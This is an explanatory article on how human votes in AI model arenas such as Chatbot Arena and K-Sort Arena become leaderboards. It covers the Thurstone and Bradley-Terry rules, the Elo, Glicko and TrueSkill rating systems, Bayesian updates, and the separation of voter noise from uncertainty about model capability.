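# Separating voter noise from uncertainty about model capability in human preference rankings

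## How human votes become a ranking of AI models

Human preference ranking compares generative AI models, which produce text, images or video on request. Most requests have no single right answer that a program could check, so people look at outputs from different models and vote for the ones they prefer. A statistical method then turns the votes into a leaderboard. Platforms that do this are called arenas. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS opened in spring 2023. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. Other groups have built arenas for narrower tasks, including *GenAI Arena* (2024) for visual generators and *DSArena* (2026) for data analysis.

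*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site of the same name collects votes. A visitor types a prompt of any kind. The site picks two models to answer it and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can continue the conversation if the first answers don't settle which is better, and then presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. To keep the vote blind, the team also filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

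Visitors compare answers instead of grading them because it would be hard to hold so many different people to one marking scheme. Later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as voters' standards went up. But their comparisons stayed stable in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the decisive votes.

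### Why a win rate is not enough

The simplest leaderboard would list the share of votes each model wins. That would be fair only if all models faced the same opponents. Suppose two models are equally good, but one faces only a weak model and wins 80% of its rounds, while the other faces only a very strong model and wins 30%. A table of win rates would put the first model 50 percentage points ahead.

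Real arenas pair models unevenly, partly by accident and partly on purpose. In Chatbot Arena's first week, the organisers matched models they expected to be close, then switched to random pairing, and added one more model near the end, according to LMSYS's launch post, *Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings* (2023). Chiang and colleagues later concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, since the order of those pairs is most in doubt. This is a sensible use of votes, but it makes the win rate a poor measure of a model's strength, because any model's win rate moves towards one half when it mostly faces near equals.

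### From score gaps to win probabilities

The usual remedy is to assume that each model has a hidden, or latent, score and that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. A win over a strong opponent then counts for more than a win over a weak one. Here the latent score is the model's capability, θ, an unknown fixed number that represents how good voters find its outputs on average. There are two classic rules for converting score gaps into probabilities.

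The older rule comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. An observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. He spaced his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

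The arithmetic needs two functions. The normal density, φ(x), is the height of the standard bell curve at the point x:

$$\varphi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2}$$

The standard normal density, φ(x), is 0.40 at the centre and 0.24 one standard deviation away. The cumulative function, Φ(x), is the area under the density curve to the left of x, which is the probability that a random draw falls below x. So Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16.

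Now let X, the judged score, be the impression that an output makes in one comparison, and let β, the preference noise, be the standard deviation of X around capability. In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases all items have the same β, and the fluctuations of the two items are independent. The difference between the two judged scores then has variance β² + β², and the rule is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_A - \theta_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

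If A's capability exceeds B's by one β, the fraction is 1/1.414, or 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so A should win 76% of the votes. Thurstone used the rule in the opposite direction, inferring the gap from the observed percentage. Every arena applies the rule to a crowd rather than a single observer, but Thurstone thought the normal curve was safe for a group only "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

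Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other rule in 1952. It gives each item a positive worth, π, and makes the chance of winning equal to the item's share of the combined worth:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}, \qquad \theta = \ln \pi$$

An item with three times the worth of its opponent wins three votes in four. On a logarithmic scale, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores, as in Thurstone's rule, but the S-shaped logistic curve replaces the bell curve. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. In a later review, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with an earlier version for chess, from 1929.

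Arenas usually convert these scores to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this by multiplying θ by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adding 1500. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. In December 2023, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo first at 1217 and an earlier GPT-4 at 1153. That 64-point gap implies a 59% chance that a voter prefers the newer model, which is a modest lead.

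Bradley found that the two rules give "very similar results in applications", and the choice hardly matters for close contests. If both curves have the same slope for evenly matched models, a logistic gap of 1 gives the favourite 73.1% of votes under Bradley-Terry and 73.5% under Thurstone's normal rule. The rules differ more in lopsided contests. At a logistic gap of 4, the underdog wins 1.8% of votes under Bradley-Terry and 0.6% under the normal rule, so an upset is about three times as likely under Bradley-Terry.

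### One vote at a time, or all votes at once

Either rule predicts votes from scores. A leaderboard needs the reverse, scores from votes, and Chatbot Arena has used two procedures in turn.

It began with Elo, the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each model carries one number, R. Before a vote, the logistic rule turns the gap between two ratings into an expected result E, between 0 and 1. After the vote, the actual result S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie, and the rating changes by

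$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

The constant K sets the size of the correction. If K = 32 and a model rated 1200 faces one rated 1000, the favourite has an expected result of 0.76. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points. If it loses, it drops 32 × 0.76, or about 24, and the opponent gains as much. With K fixed, the change depends only on the two ratings and the result, so a model with five votes moves as much as one with fifty thousand. The United States Chess Federation reduced this problem by giving experienced players a smaller K, a rough way of treating some ratings as more trustworthy than others.

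Elo ratings also depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start at 1000 and split two votes. If A wins first and then loses, it finishes at 998.5, because losing as the slight favourite takes away more points than the first win added. If A loses first and then wins, it finishes at 1001.5. Over thousands of votes, the most recent have the most influence, which suits chess players who improve but makes little sense for a model whose weights never change. *am-ELO* (2025) attributes the inconsistency of Elo leaderboards to this dependence on order. Early on, the organisers of Chatbot Arena could not find a K that kept ratings stable and still let new models climb quickly, so they shuffled the votes and computed scores over 1,000 different orders.

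LMSYS changed its method in December 2023, as its *New models & Elo system update* (2023) explains. Because the site keeps every vote, it can fit the Bradley-Terry rule to all of them together. The fit finds the scores that make the full record of votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. The order of the votes does not affect the scores, because the probability of the record is a product with one factor for each vote, and that product is the same in any order.

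Bradley uses a small example to show how the fit handles uneven opponents. Tasters made 372 pairwise comparisons among four versions of a food product.

| Version | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate | Worth after one pass | Final worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 251 | 66 | 26% | 0.137 | 0.108 |
| T2 | 261 | 205 | 79% | 0.409 | 0.519 |
| T3 | 117 | 56 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.229 |
| T4 | 115 | 45 | 39% | 0.204 | 0.143 |

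The calculation starts by giving all four versions a worth of 0.25. Each pass multiplies a version's worth by its actual wins divided by the wins that the current worths predict, then rescales the four worths to add up to one. After the first pass, the worths are the win rates, rescaled. Later passes adjust for the strength of each version's opponents. T1 had 140 of its 251 comparisons against T2, by far the strongest version, so the adjustment raises T1 from two-thirds of T4's worth to three-quarters. T1 still comes last, although a plain count of wins would have placed it second. The worths settle to four decimals after about ten passes. The final worths imply that T2 should have won about 116 of its 140 comparisons with T1, and it won 112.

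### K-Sort Arena and the single-number rating

*K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that images are quicker to judge than text, which is mostly what Chatbot Arena compares. The platform ranks models that generate images or videos from a written description. A visitor enters a prompt, or draws one from a pool of 5,000, and sees the outputs of four anonymous models. Depending on the voting mode, the visitor either picks the best output or ranks all four. A full ranking implies a result for each of the six possible pairs, so a single round yields more information than a choice between two outputs.

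Li and colleagues also object that an Elo rating is a single number, which "cannot ensure reliability." A rating of 1200 looks the same whether a model has ten votes or ten thousand. The objection is valid for Elo, but Chatbot Arena had stopped using Elo for its published scores months earlier. Bradley-Terry leaderboards include confidence intervals. In a sample leaderboard in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's description of its ranking software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124 and an interval of about 13 points, while a preview version of the same model has a rating of 1098 and an interval of about 32. The software computes these intervals after it has calculated the scores. K-Sort Arena instead makes uncertainty part of the score and uses it to determine how much each new vote changes a model's score.

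That approach is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one believes about an unknown quantity before a piece of evidence arrives, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution after taking the evidence into account. The update multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by how probable that value made the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a new model beats some reference model either 40% or 60% of the time, and the prior treats both win rates as equally likely. If the new model wins a vote, the posterior probability of the higher win rate is 60%. This posterior serves as the prior for the next vote, and a second win raises the 60% to 69%. K-Sort Arena does the same with a bell curve over all possible capabilities instead of two candidate values. The centre of the curve is the current estimate, and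 its standard deviation, the capability uncertainty σ, shrinks as votes come in.

Separating voter noise from uncertainty about capability should help when a vote goes against the ratings, as when the model rated 1200 loses to the model rated 1000. The voter may have been careless, had unusual taste, or seen the favourite on a bad prompt. Even if both ratings are exactly right, the Elo formula predicts about one such upset in every four votes. Alternatively, the 1200 may have come from a few lucky wins and never been right. The ratings should hardly move in the first case and should move a long way in the second, but Elo takes 24 points off the favourite in both. Nobody can check the vote against the truth, because a judgement of this kind has, as Thurstone put it in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, "no objective criterion" of correctness. A ranking method therefore has only the other votes from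 which to estimate how much of the surprise came from a noisy voter and how much from a wrong rating.

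## Preference noise and capability uncertainty as two levels of one model

K-Sort Arena gives each of these two sources of surprise its own bell curve. Li and colleagues describe what the votes so far imply about the capability of model i, and then how one of its outputs fares in a single comparison:

$$\theta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\, \sigma_i^2), \qquad\quad X_i \mid \theta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_i,\, \beta_i^2)$$

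Here N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the vertical bar means "given". The current estimate of capability is μ, and its uncertainty is σ. X is an output's judged score, and the output with the higher score wins the vote.

The two expressions have the same form but describe different things. The preference noise β measures how much X varies between voters and prompts. A model's capability is fixed, and the capability uncertainty σ measures how far the estimate may be from it. Someone who knew both models' capabilities exactly would have σ = 0 but still could not be certain which model would win the next vote.

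Statisticians call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) applies the same terms to AI systems that stand in for human judges, and defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that "no further labelling removes". The notation is less standard than the terminology. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), for instance, uses σ for the noise.

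### How the two variances add up

A judged score can miss the estimate μ in two ways. The capability may differ from the estimate, and the score may differ from the capability:

$$X_i - \mu_i = (\theta_i - \mu_i) + (X_i - \theta_i)$$

The first difference has variance σ² and the second has variance β². The model treats them as independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i) = \sigma_i^2 + \beta_i^2$$

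Votes reduce only the first term. We can illustrate this with the scale of TrueSkill, the rating system Herbrich, Minka and Graepel described in *TrueSkill* (2006) for Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service. Every new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (8.33), and β is half the starting σ (4.17). People who rank AI systems still use these defaults. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) starts language models at 25 and 25/3, and *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) uses all three values to rank competing prompts.

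For a new model, the variance of the judged score is 69.4 from uncertainty about capability plus 17.4 from voter noise, or 86.8 in total, so uncertainty about capability makes up four-fifths of it. Once σ has fallen to 0.5, the variance is 0.25 + 17.4, and noise makes up nearly 99% of it. The standard deviation of the judged score falls from 9.3 to 4.2, and more votes cannot reduce it below 4.17, the standard deviation of the noise alone.

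These proportions also determine how much of a surprising vote to attribute to voter noise and how much to error in the ratings. The gap between two judged scores has four sources of variance, a σ² and a β² for each model, and Bayes' rule divides the surprise among them in proportion to their size. In an upset between two new models, 80% of the surprise is attributed to error in the capability estimates. Between two models with σ = 0.5, only 1.4% is, and the rest is attributed to noise.

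### The chance of winning and the chance of being better

Suppose model A's capability exceeds model B's by 2 points. With β at 4.17 for both, Thurstone's rule gives A's chance of winning a vote as

$$P(A \text{ wins} \mid \theta_A, \theta_B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\times 4.17}\right) = 0.63$$

A will keep winning about 63% of its votes against B as long as the models, the voters and the kinds of prompt stay the same. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of that rate more precise but doesn't raise the rate.

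The probability that A is the better model is a separate quantity. It depends on the estimates and their uncertainties, and β does not appear in it:

$$P(\theta_A > \theta_B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

If the estimates are 2 points apart and each has σ = 0.5, the denominator is 0.71 and the probability that A is better is 99.8%, even though B still wins more than a third of the votes.

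In practice nobody knows θ, so a forecast of the next vote has to allow for both levels:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \beta_A^2 + \beta_B^2}}\right)$$

The table holds the estimated gap at 2 and β at 4.17, and lets σ shrink.

| σ of each model | Chance that A is better | Chance that A wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8.33 | 57% | 56% |
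| 4.17 | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 76% | 62% |
| 1 | 92% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 63% |

The two probabilities start close together, which may be why people confuse them. The chance of being better then rises towards 100%, while the chance of winning levels off at 63%.

Real rankings contain pairs like this. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had AI agents play a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which seven players bargain and vote each other out, and the eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy fitted a Bayesian ranking to 999 games among 49 language models, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry rule to more than two competitors. The fit gives the leader, GPT-5.5, a 64.4% chance of beating second-placed GPT-5.2 head to head, and a 99.8% probability of having the higher skill, almost the same as in the invented example. GPT-5.2 has a 52% chance of beating third-placed GPT-5.3-Codex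 and a 66% probability of having the higher skill, so the order of those two remains uncertain.

The same results show why a leaderboard should report expected win rates as well as confidence in the order. The probability that GPT-5.3-Codex is better than Kimi K2.5 rounds to 100%, as does the probability that it is better than DeepSeek-R1-0528. But its expected win rate is 78% against Kimi K2.5 and 92% against DeepSeek-R1-0528. The voters here were AI agents, but the same distinction would apply to human voters.

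### What noise costs in votes

β does not appear in the formula for A being better, but it affects how many votes are needed to show that A is better. If A and B are compared in n direct votes, the share A wins has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is A's true win rate. A conventional test at the 95% level separates the models once that share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. With p = 63%, the expected share meets this threshold after about 50 votes. If β doubles to 8.33 and the capabilities stay the same, A's win rate falls to 57% and the same test needs about 210 votes.

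The fourfold increase follows from a simple approximation. Write Δ for the gap in capability. When Δ is small, the win rate exceeds one half by about 0.28 Δ/β, and the number of votes needed is

$$n \approx \pi z^2 \left(\frac{\beta}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 12 \left(\frac{\beta}{\Delta}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } z = 1.96$$

Doubling the noise therefore costs as much as halving the gap.

Fifty votes is a bare minimum, however, because when the expected share is right at the threshold, the actual share falls short about half the time and the test misses a real difference. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a comparison needs about 2.63/δ² votes to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% confidence level, where δ is the distance of the win rate from one half and ties do not count. That is about 150 votes for the first example and 580 for the noisier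 one.

Margins as thin as the one in the noisier example are fairly common. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each, and in six of them the favourite won 60% or less. The median margin in those six was 7 points, which requires about 500 votes. Such near-ties also made up 14% of the comparisons in a data set of generated images and 41% in one of computer code.

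Lee warns that a failed test does not show two models to be equal. In the terms used here, it may only mean that σ is still large compared with the gap. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate how many a full comparison would need, and gives the example of a model that wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a need for 731. That estimate is unreliable. With 50 votes, the 95% interval around 56% runs from 42% to 70%, so the pilot can't establish which model is ahead. It can rule out a very large gap, but it gives little indication of how many hundreds of votes are needed to detect a small one.

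The number of votes needed to measure a win rate, rather than just find the better model, hardly depends on β. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports from simulations based on Chatbot Arena data that about 260 direct votes give a pair's win rate to within 3 percentage points. This matches the standard error for 260 fair coin tosses, 0.5/√260 ≈ 0.031. Noise increases the number of votes needed to learn which model is more capable because it moves win rates towards one half, where an error of 3 points can reverse the order.

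Votes reduce only σ, so total variance is a poor guide to where the next votes should go. A model with erratic outputs would still have a large variance after ten thousand votes, and ten thousand more would barely change it. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* tested the equivalent choice for AI judges on ChaosNLI, a data set of human disagreement. Sending items to human experts in order of epistemic uncertainty made better use of a limited labeling budget than going by total uncertainty, but did no better than a rule based on counts. The same might be true of an arena, because σ depends largely on how many votes a model has had.

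### When a leaderboard leaves one of them out

Elo leaves out σ and so treats all ratings as equally precise, which Glickman (2000) calls its fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. As a result, ratings never settle. Glickman reports that some chess server players saw their ratings change enormously after a couple of hours of games. By a rough calculation with K = 32, the rating of a model that plays evenly matched opponents of known strength will keep fluctuating around its true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points, whether the model has a thousand votes or a million. For comparison, the top two models on Chatbot Arena were 64 points apart in December 2023.

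Ignoring uncertainty about capability also makes forecasts overconfident. Suppose a new model has had a lucky start, and its estimate is 10 points above an established model's on the TrueSkill scale. If σ is 6 for the new model and 0.5 for the established one, the new model has an 88% chance of winning the next vote between them. Treating both estimates as exact would give 96%.

Leaving out β does more damage. With no noise, one vote would prove that the winner is the better model. As soon as two models had each won a vote against the other, the system would face a record that no pair of capabilities could produce. A value of β that is merely too small causes a milder form of the same trouble. After a single vote between two new models, the probability that the winner is better is

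$$P(\text{winner is better}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \beta^2}}\right)$$

where σ₀ is the starting uncertainty. On TrueSkill's defaults this is 85%, which is a lot of confidence to take from one vote.

Only the ratio of β to σ₀ enters the formula, since multiplying every score and every standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction. The best ratio depends on the contest. In *TrueSkill Through Time*, Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues applied an extended version of the system to 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006. They fixed σ₀ at 400 and tried many values of β. The fit varied little unless β was too small, and it was best at β = 480. This ratio of 1.2, compared with 0.5 in the Xbox defaults, reduces the 85% to 72%.

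AI models may also need a higher ratio of β to σ₀ than the default of one half. At the default, the favourite should win 91% of votes in the median pair of models. The median was 82% in Lee's 34 well-sampled pairs from Chatbot Arena, and Lee thinks clear-cut pairs are over-represented among them. Li and colleagues' paper gives no value for β, so readers can't convert the μ and σ on K-Sort Arena's leaderboard into win probabilities.

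A leaderboard that includes both levels can still be wrong if the rule connecting capability to votes is wrong. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that a single score per model gives inaccurate odds for closely related models, such as two versions of the same system. The implied odds were too close to even, by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. In simulations, the estimated win rate stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were spread over other opponents. In such a case, σ keeps shrinking as votes accumulate, even though the prediction stays wrong.

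The pattern may arise because related models produce similar outputs, so a prompt or voter that suits one tends to suit the other. The formulas above assume independent noise in the two judged scores. If the correlation were 0.5, the noise in their difference would have half the variance, and a gap of 2 points would produce a 68% win rate instead of 63%. The paper shows that win rates between related models are mispredicted, but not that shared noise is the cause.

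### From Elo to K-Sort Arena

K-Sort Arena took its two levels from the rating systems of chess and video games. Elo already had the lower one. As Herbrich and colleagues describe it, a player's performance in each game varies normally around the player's skill, with the same fixed variance for everyone. They also show what is inside the constant K:

$$K = \alpha\,\beta\,\sqrt{\pi}$$

The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a new result gets against the old rating. This weight should depend on σ, but basic Elo uses the same α for everyone. Chess organisers worked around this by lowering K for experienced players and by marking ratings as provisional until a player had completed some number of games, such as 20.

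Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, replaced the patch with a second number for each player. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, calls this number, the ratings deviation or RD, the main innovation of the system. It corresponds to σ. A player with a large RD gains or loses many points per game, while opponents of such a player gain or lose little, because a result against someone of unknown strength is weak evidence. To predict a result, Glicko multiplies the rating gap by a factor that depends on the opponent's RD:

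$$g(\mathrm{RD}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2\,\mathrm{RD}^2/\pi^2}}, \qquad q = \frac{\ln 10}{400}$$

The formula adds the variance from noise to the variance from rating uncertainty. The logistic curve for chess ratings has a standard deviation of π/(√3 q), or 315 points, which is the noise in the difference between two players' performances. The factor g is this standard deviation divided by the combined standard deviation of noise and rating uncertainty, √(315² + RD²). A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76 if the opponent's RD is 50, and 0.68 if it is 350. Glicko therefore has both levels, although its curve fixes the amount of noise.

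TrueSkill made the noise an explicit parameter, β, and extended the method to teams and to games with more than two sides. Herbrich and colleagues credit Glicko with the idea of representing each player's skill as a bell curve. When they compared TrueSkill with Elo on one-against-one games from the *Halo 2* beta, TrueSkill picked the wrong winner 32.4% of the time, nearly the same as Elo's 33.2%.

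A second test separated the systems more clearly. Each system selected the 20% of games it rated as most evenly matched, and the other system predicted the results. Elo was wrong on 41% of TrueSkill's selection, while TrueSkill was wrong on 31% of Elo's. Many games that looked even on Elo ratings were not evenly matched. The test does not isolate the value of tracking σ, because some of the improvement could come from other features of TrueSkill, such as its treatment of draws.

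K-Sort Arena keeps TrueSkill's structure but makes two changes. TrueSkill adds a small amount, (σ₀/100)², to each player's variance between games because players improve or get rusty. K-Sort Arena's formulas omit this term, which would stop σ from falling below about 0.8 if it were added after every vote, even for an AI model whose weights never change. The formulas also allow each model its own β. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' reason for including β, which is that people vote inconsistently. A separate β for each model ties the noise to the model that made the output, and the formulas have no term for the voter.

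### How separate the two levels are

Li and colleagues call preference noise "orthogonal" to the uncertainty σ. This is right in the sense that, before a vote, the error in the estimate and the noise in the judgement are independent, so their variances add without a cross term. Knowing that a model has had few votes doesn't help predict how erratic its judged scores are.

Capability and noise are no longer independent once the vote is known. If A beats a strong opponent, either A is more capable than estimated or its output was unusually good for that comparison. The more the win was due to an unusually good output, the less extra capability is needed to explain it. Only repeated votes can separate the two explanations, because the noise averages out over many comparisons and leaves the effect of capability.

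The votes alone also don't determine the size of β. If voters became twice as erratic and every gap in capability doubled, the expected record of wins and losses would stay the same. Herbrich and colleagues used one value of β for every game on Xbox Live and found that players' estimated skills lay close together in games of chance such as UNO and far apart in realistic racing games. Because β was fixed, the extra luck in UNO could only show up as smaller estimated gaps between players. Similarly, an arena with careless voters and a fixed β would show its models close together, and a reader could mistake the voters' carelessness for similar capability among the models.

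Finally, β controls how fast σ falls. It appears in the denominator of the rule that shrinks σ after each vote, so noisier votes shrink σ less. On the TrueSkill scale, a new model facing evenly matched opponents of known capability needs about 220 votes to bring σ down from 8.33 to 0.5, or about 870 if β is twice as large.

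## How one pairwise vote changes the estimates

After each vote, K-Sort Arena updates μ and σ for every model in the comparison. Li and colleagues derive the formulas for the simplest case, two outputs and a clear winner, from Bayes' rule. Weng and Lin (2011) had already published the same calculation for games, in nearly the same notation, in *A Bayesian Approximation Method for Online Ranking*. For two players, the result is TrueSkill's update.

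### From a vote to a posterior

Suppose model 1 beats model 2. If we knew both capabilities, Thurstone's rule would give the probability of this result:

$$P(\text{1 beats 2} \mid \theta_1, \theta_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_1 - \theta_2}{b}\right), \qquad b^2 = \beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2$$

Here b is the combined noise of the two judged scores. Read as a function of the two unknown capabilities, the formula is the likelihood of the vote. It is close to 1 where θ₁ is far above θ₂ and close to 0 where it is far below. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the two bell curves that describe what earlier votes implied about each model:

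$$P(\theta_1, \theta_2 \mid \text{vote}) \;\propto\; \mathcal{N}(\theta_1;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2)\;\mathcal{N}(\theta_2;\, \mu_2, \sigma_2^2)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_1 - \theta_2}{b}\right)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and N(θ; μ, σ²) is the height at θ of the bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². This posterior covers both capabilities at once, but a leaderboard needs an estimate for each model separately. To get model 1's, we integrate out the opponent, which means averaging the likelihood over every capability that model 2 might have, weighted by how probable each one is. In their supplement, Li and colleagues do this by writing Φ as an integral and changing the order of integration. The answer also follows from adding variances. For a given θ₁, the gap between the two judged scores can differ from θ₁ − μ₂ because of noise in either score or because model 2's estimate is wrong,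 so the three variances add:

$$P(\theta_1 \mid \text{vote}) \;\propto\; \mathcal{N}(\theta_1;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

Uncertainty about the opponent's capability therefore has the same effect as a noisier vote. On TrueSkill's default scale, the denominator is 5.9 if model 2's capability is known exactly and 10.2 if model 2 is new.

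### The new mean and variance

Averaging over θ₁ as well gives the probability that the system would have assigned to this result before the vote. It equals Φ(x), where

$$c^2 = \beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2, \qquad x = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{c}$$

Here c is the standard deviation of the gap between the judged scores, including all four sources of variance. The variable x is the winner's estimated lead divided by c, so it is negative if the winner was behind.

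The supplement finds the new mean by another change in the order of integration and leaves out the variance. A shorter route gives both. If the centre μ₁ of a bell curve moves slightly, the height of the curve at θ₁ changes by a fraction proportional to (θ₁ − μ₁)/σ₁². It follows that the slope of ln Φ(x) with respect to μ₁ equals the change in the mean divided by σ₁². The second derivative gives the change in the variance in the same way. The results are

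$$\hat\mu_1 = \mu_1 + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{c}\,V(x), \qquad \hat\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_1^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_1^2}{c^2}\,W(x)\right)$$

with

$$V(x) = \frac{\varphi(x)}{\Phi(x)}, \qquad W(x) = V(x)\,\bigl(V(x) + x\bigr)$$

The loser's mean falls by σ₂²V(x)/c, and its variance shrinks by the same formula with σ₂ in place of σ₁.

*The Math Behind TrueSkill* (Moser, 2010) explains V and W by picturing the joint probability of the two sides' judged scores as a hill over a flat map. The result cuts away the part of the hill where the loser scored higher. In the remaining part, the average gap between the scores is larger by c·V(x), and the gap's variance is smaller by the fraction W(x). The factor σ₁²/c² is the share of the gap's variance that comes from uncertainty about model 1, and it determines how much of each change passes to model 1's estimate.

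Two new models on TrueSkill's defaults each start with an estimate of 25 and a σ of 8.33, and β is 4.17. That makes c about 13.2 and x zero, with V(0) = 0.80 and W(0) = 0.64. Learning who won raises the expected gap between the winner's and loser's judged scores from 0 to 10.5 points. Each model's uncertainty accounts for 40% of the gap's variance, so the winner's estimate rises by 4.2 points to 29.2 and the loser's falls to 20.8. Voter noise accounts for the remaining 20% of the variance, and its share of the 10.5 points changes neither estimate. Each model's variance falls by 0.40 × 0.64, or about 25%, which reduces σ from 8.33 to 7.19.

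The σ terms in c are essential. Weng and Lin examined a shortcut that evaluates the likelihood only at the current estimates, which leaves just the β terms in c. With two new models, the shortcut would raise the winner's estimate to 34.4 and make its variance negative. Weng and Lin correct this by adding each σ² back.

### How far a vote moves a model

The table applies the formulas to several contests on the same scale. The established models have σ = 1, and β is 4.17 in every row except the second.

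| Contest | Winner's gain | Winner's σ |
|---|---|---|
| Two new models | 4.21 | 8.33 → 7.19 |
| Two new models, β doubled | 3.32 | 8.33 → 7.64 |
| New model beats an established one with the same estimate | 5.40 | 8.33 → 6.34 |
| Two established models with the same estimate | 0.13 | 1 → 0.991 |
| Established model wins from 20 points behind | 0.59 | 1 → 0.987 |
| Established model wins from 20 points ahead | 0.0003 | no visible change |

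Doubling β raises the share of the surprise attributed to noise from 20% to 50%, so the winner's rating rises only to 28.3. Raising confidence in the ratings reduces the gain much more. In an even contest, the winner gains less than one-thirtieth as much when both models are established as when both are new. Elo with K = 32 would award the winner 16 points in each of the first four rows.

Graepel and Herbrich (2006), two of TrueSkill's inventors, note that Elo with a small constant step can take more than 100 games to reach a player's true level. The factor σ²/c starts large and shrinks as votes accumulate, which avoids having to choose between a large constant step and a small one.

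As in Glicko, one vote can also change the two models' estimates by different amounts. In the third row, the new model gains 5.40 points, while the established model loses 0.08.

Making the step depend on σ does not always improve predictions, however. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) describes experiments by Ingram in which Glicko did no better than standard Elo and slightly worse than a version of Glicko with constant variance.

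Results from AI arenas are mixed too. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replayed Chatbot Arena votes in order and had each rating system predict every result, including ties, before updating on it. TrueSkill predicted 46.9% of votes correctly for search-equipped models and 47.2% for models that read images, compared with 43.9% and 42.8% for Elo. But a Bradley-Terry rating updated one vote at a time scored 46.3% and 47.0%, and its formula has the same form as Elo's, with a constant step and no σ. Elo's deficit may therefore come more from a badly chosen step size than from the lack of σ.

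### What the normal approximation loses

The exact posterior for model 1 is a bell curve multiplied by an S-shaped curve, which makes it slightly lopsided. Each new vote would multiply it by another S-shaped curve, so the exact calculation would keep growing. TrueSkill avoids this by replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, then using that as the prior for the next vote. Herbrich and colleagues note that this is the closest normal distribution as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. K-Sort Arena does the same when it stores only μ and σ.

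Replacing the exact posterior with a normal distribution introduces little error. After a first vote between two new models, the probability that the winner's capability is below 25 is 28.2% under the exact posterior and 27.9% under the normal distribution.

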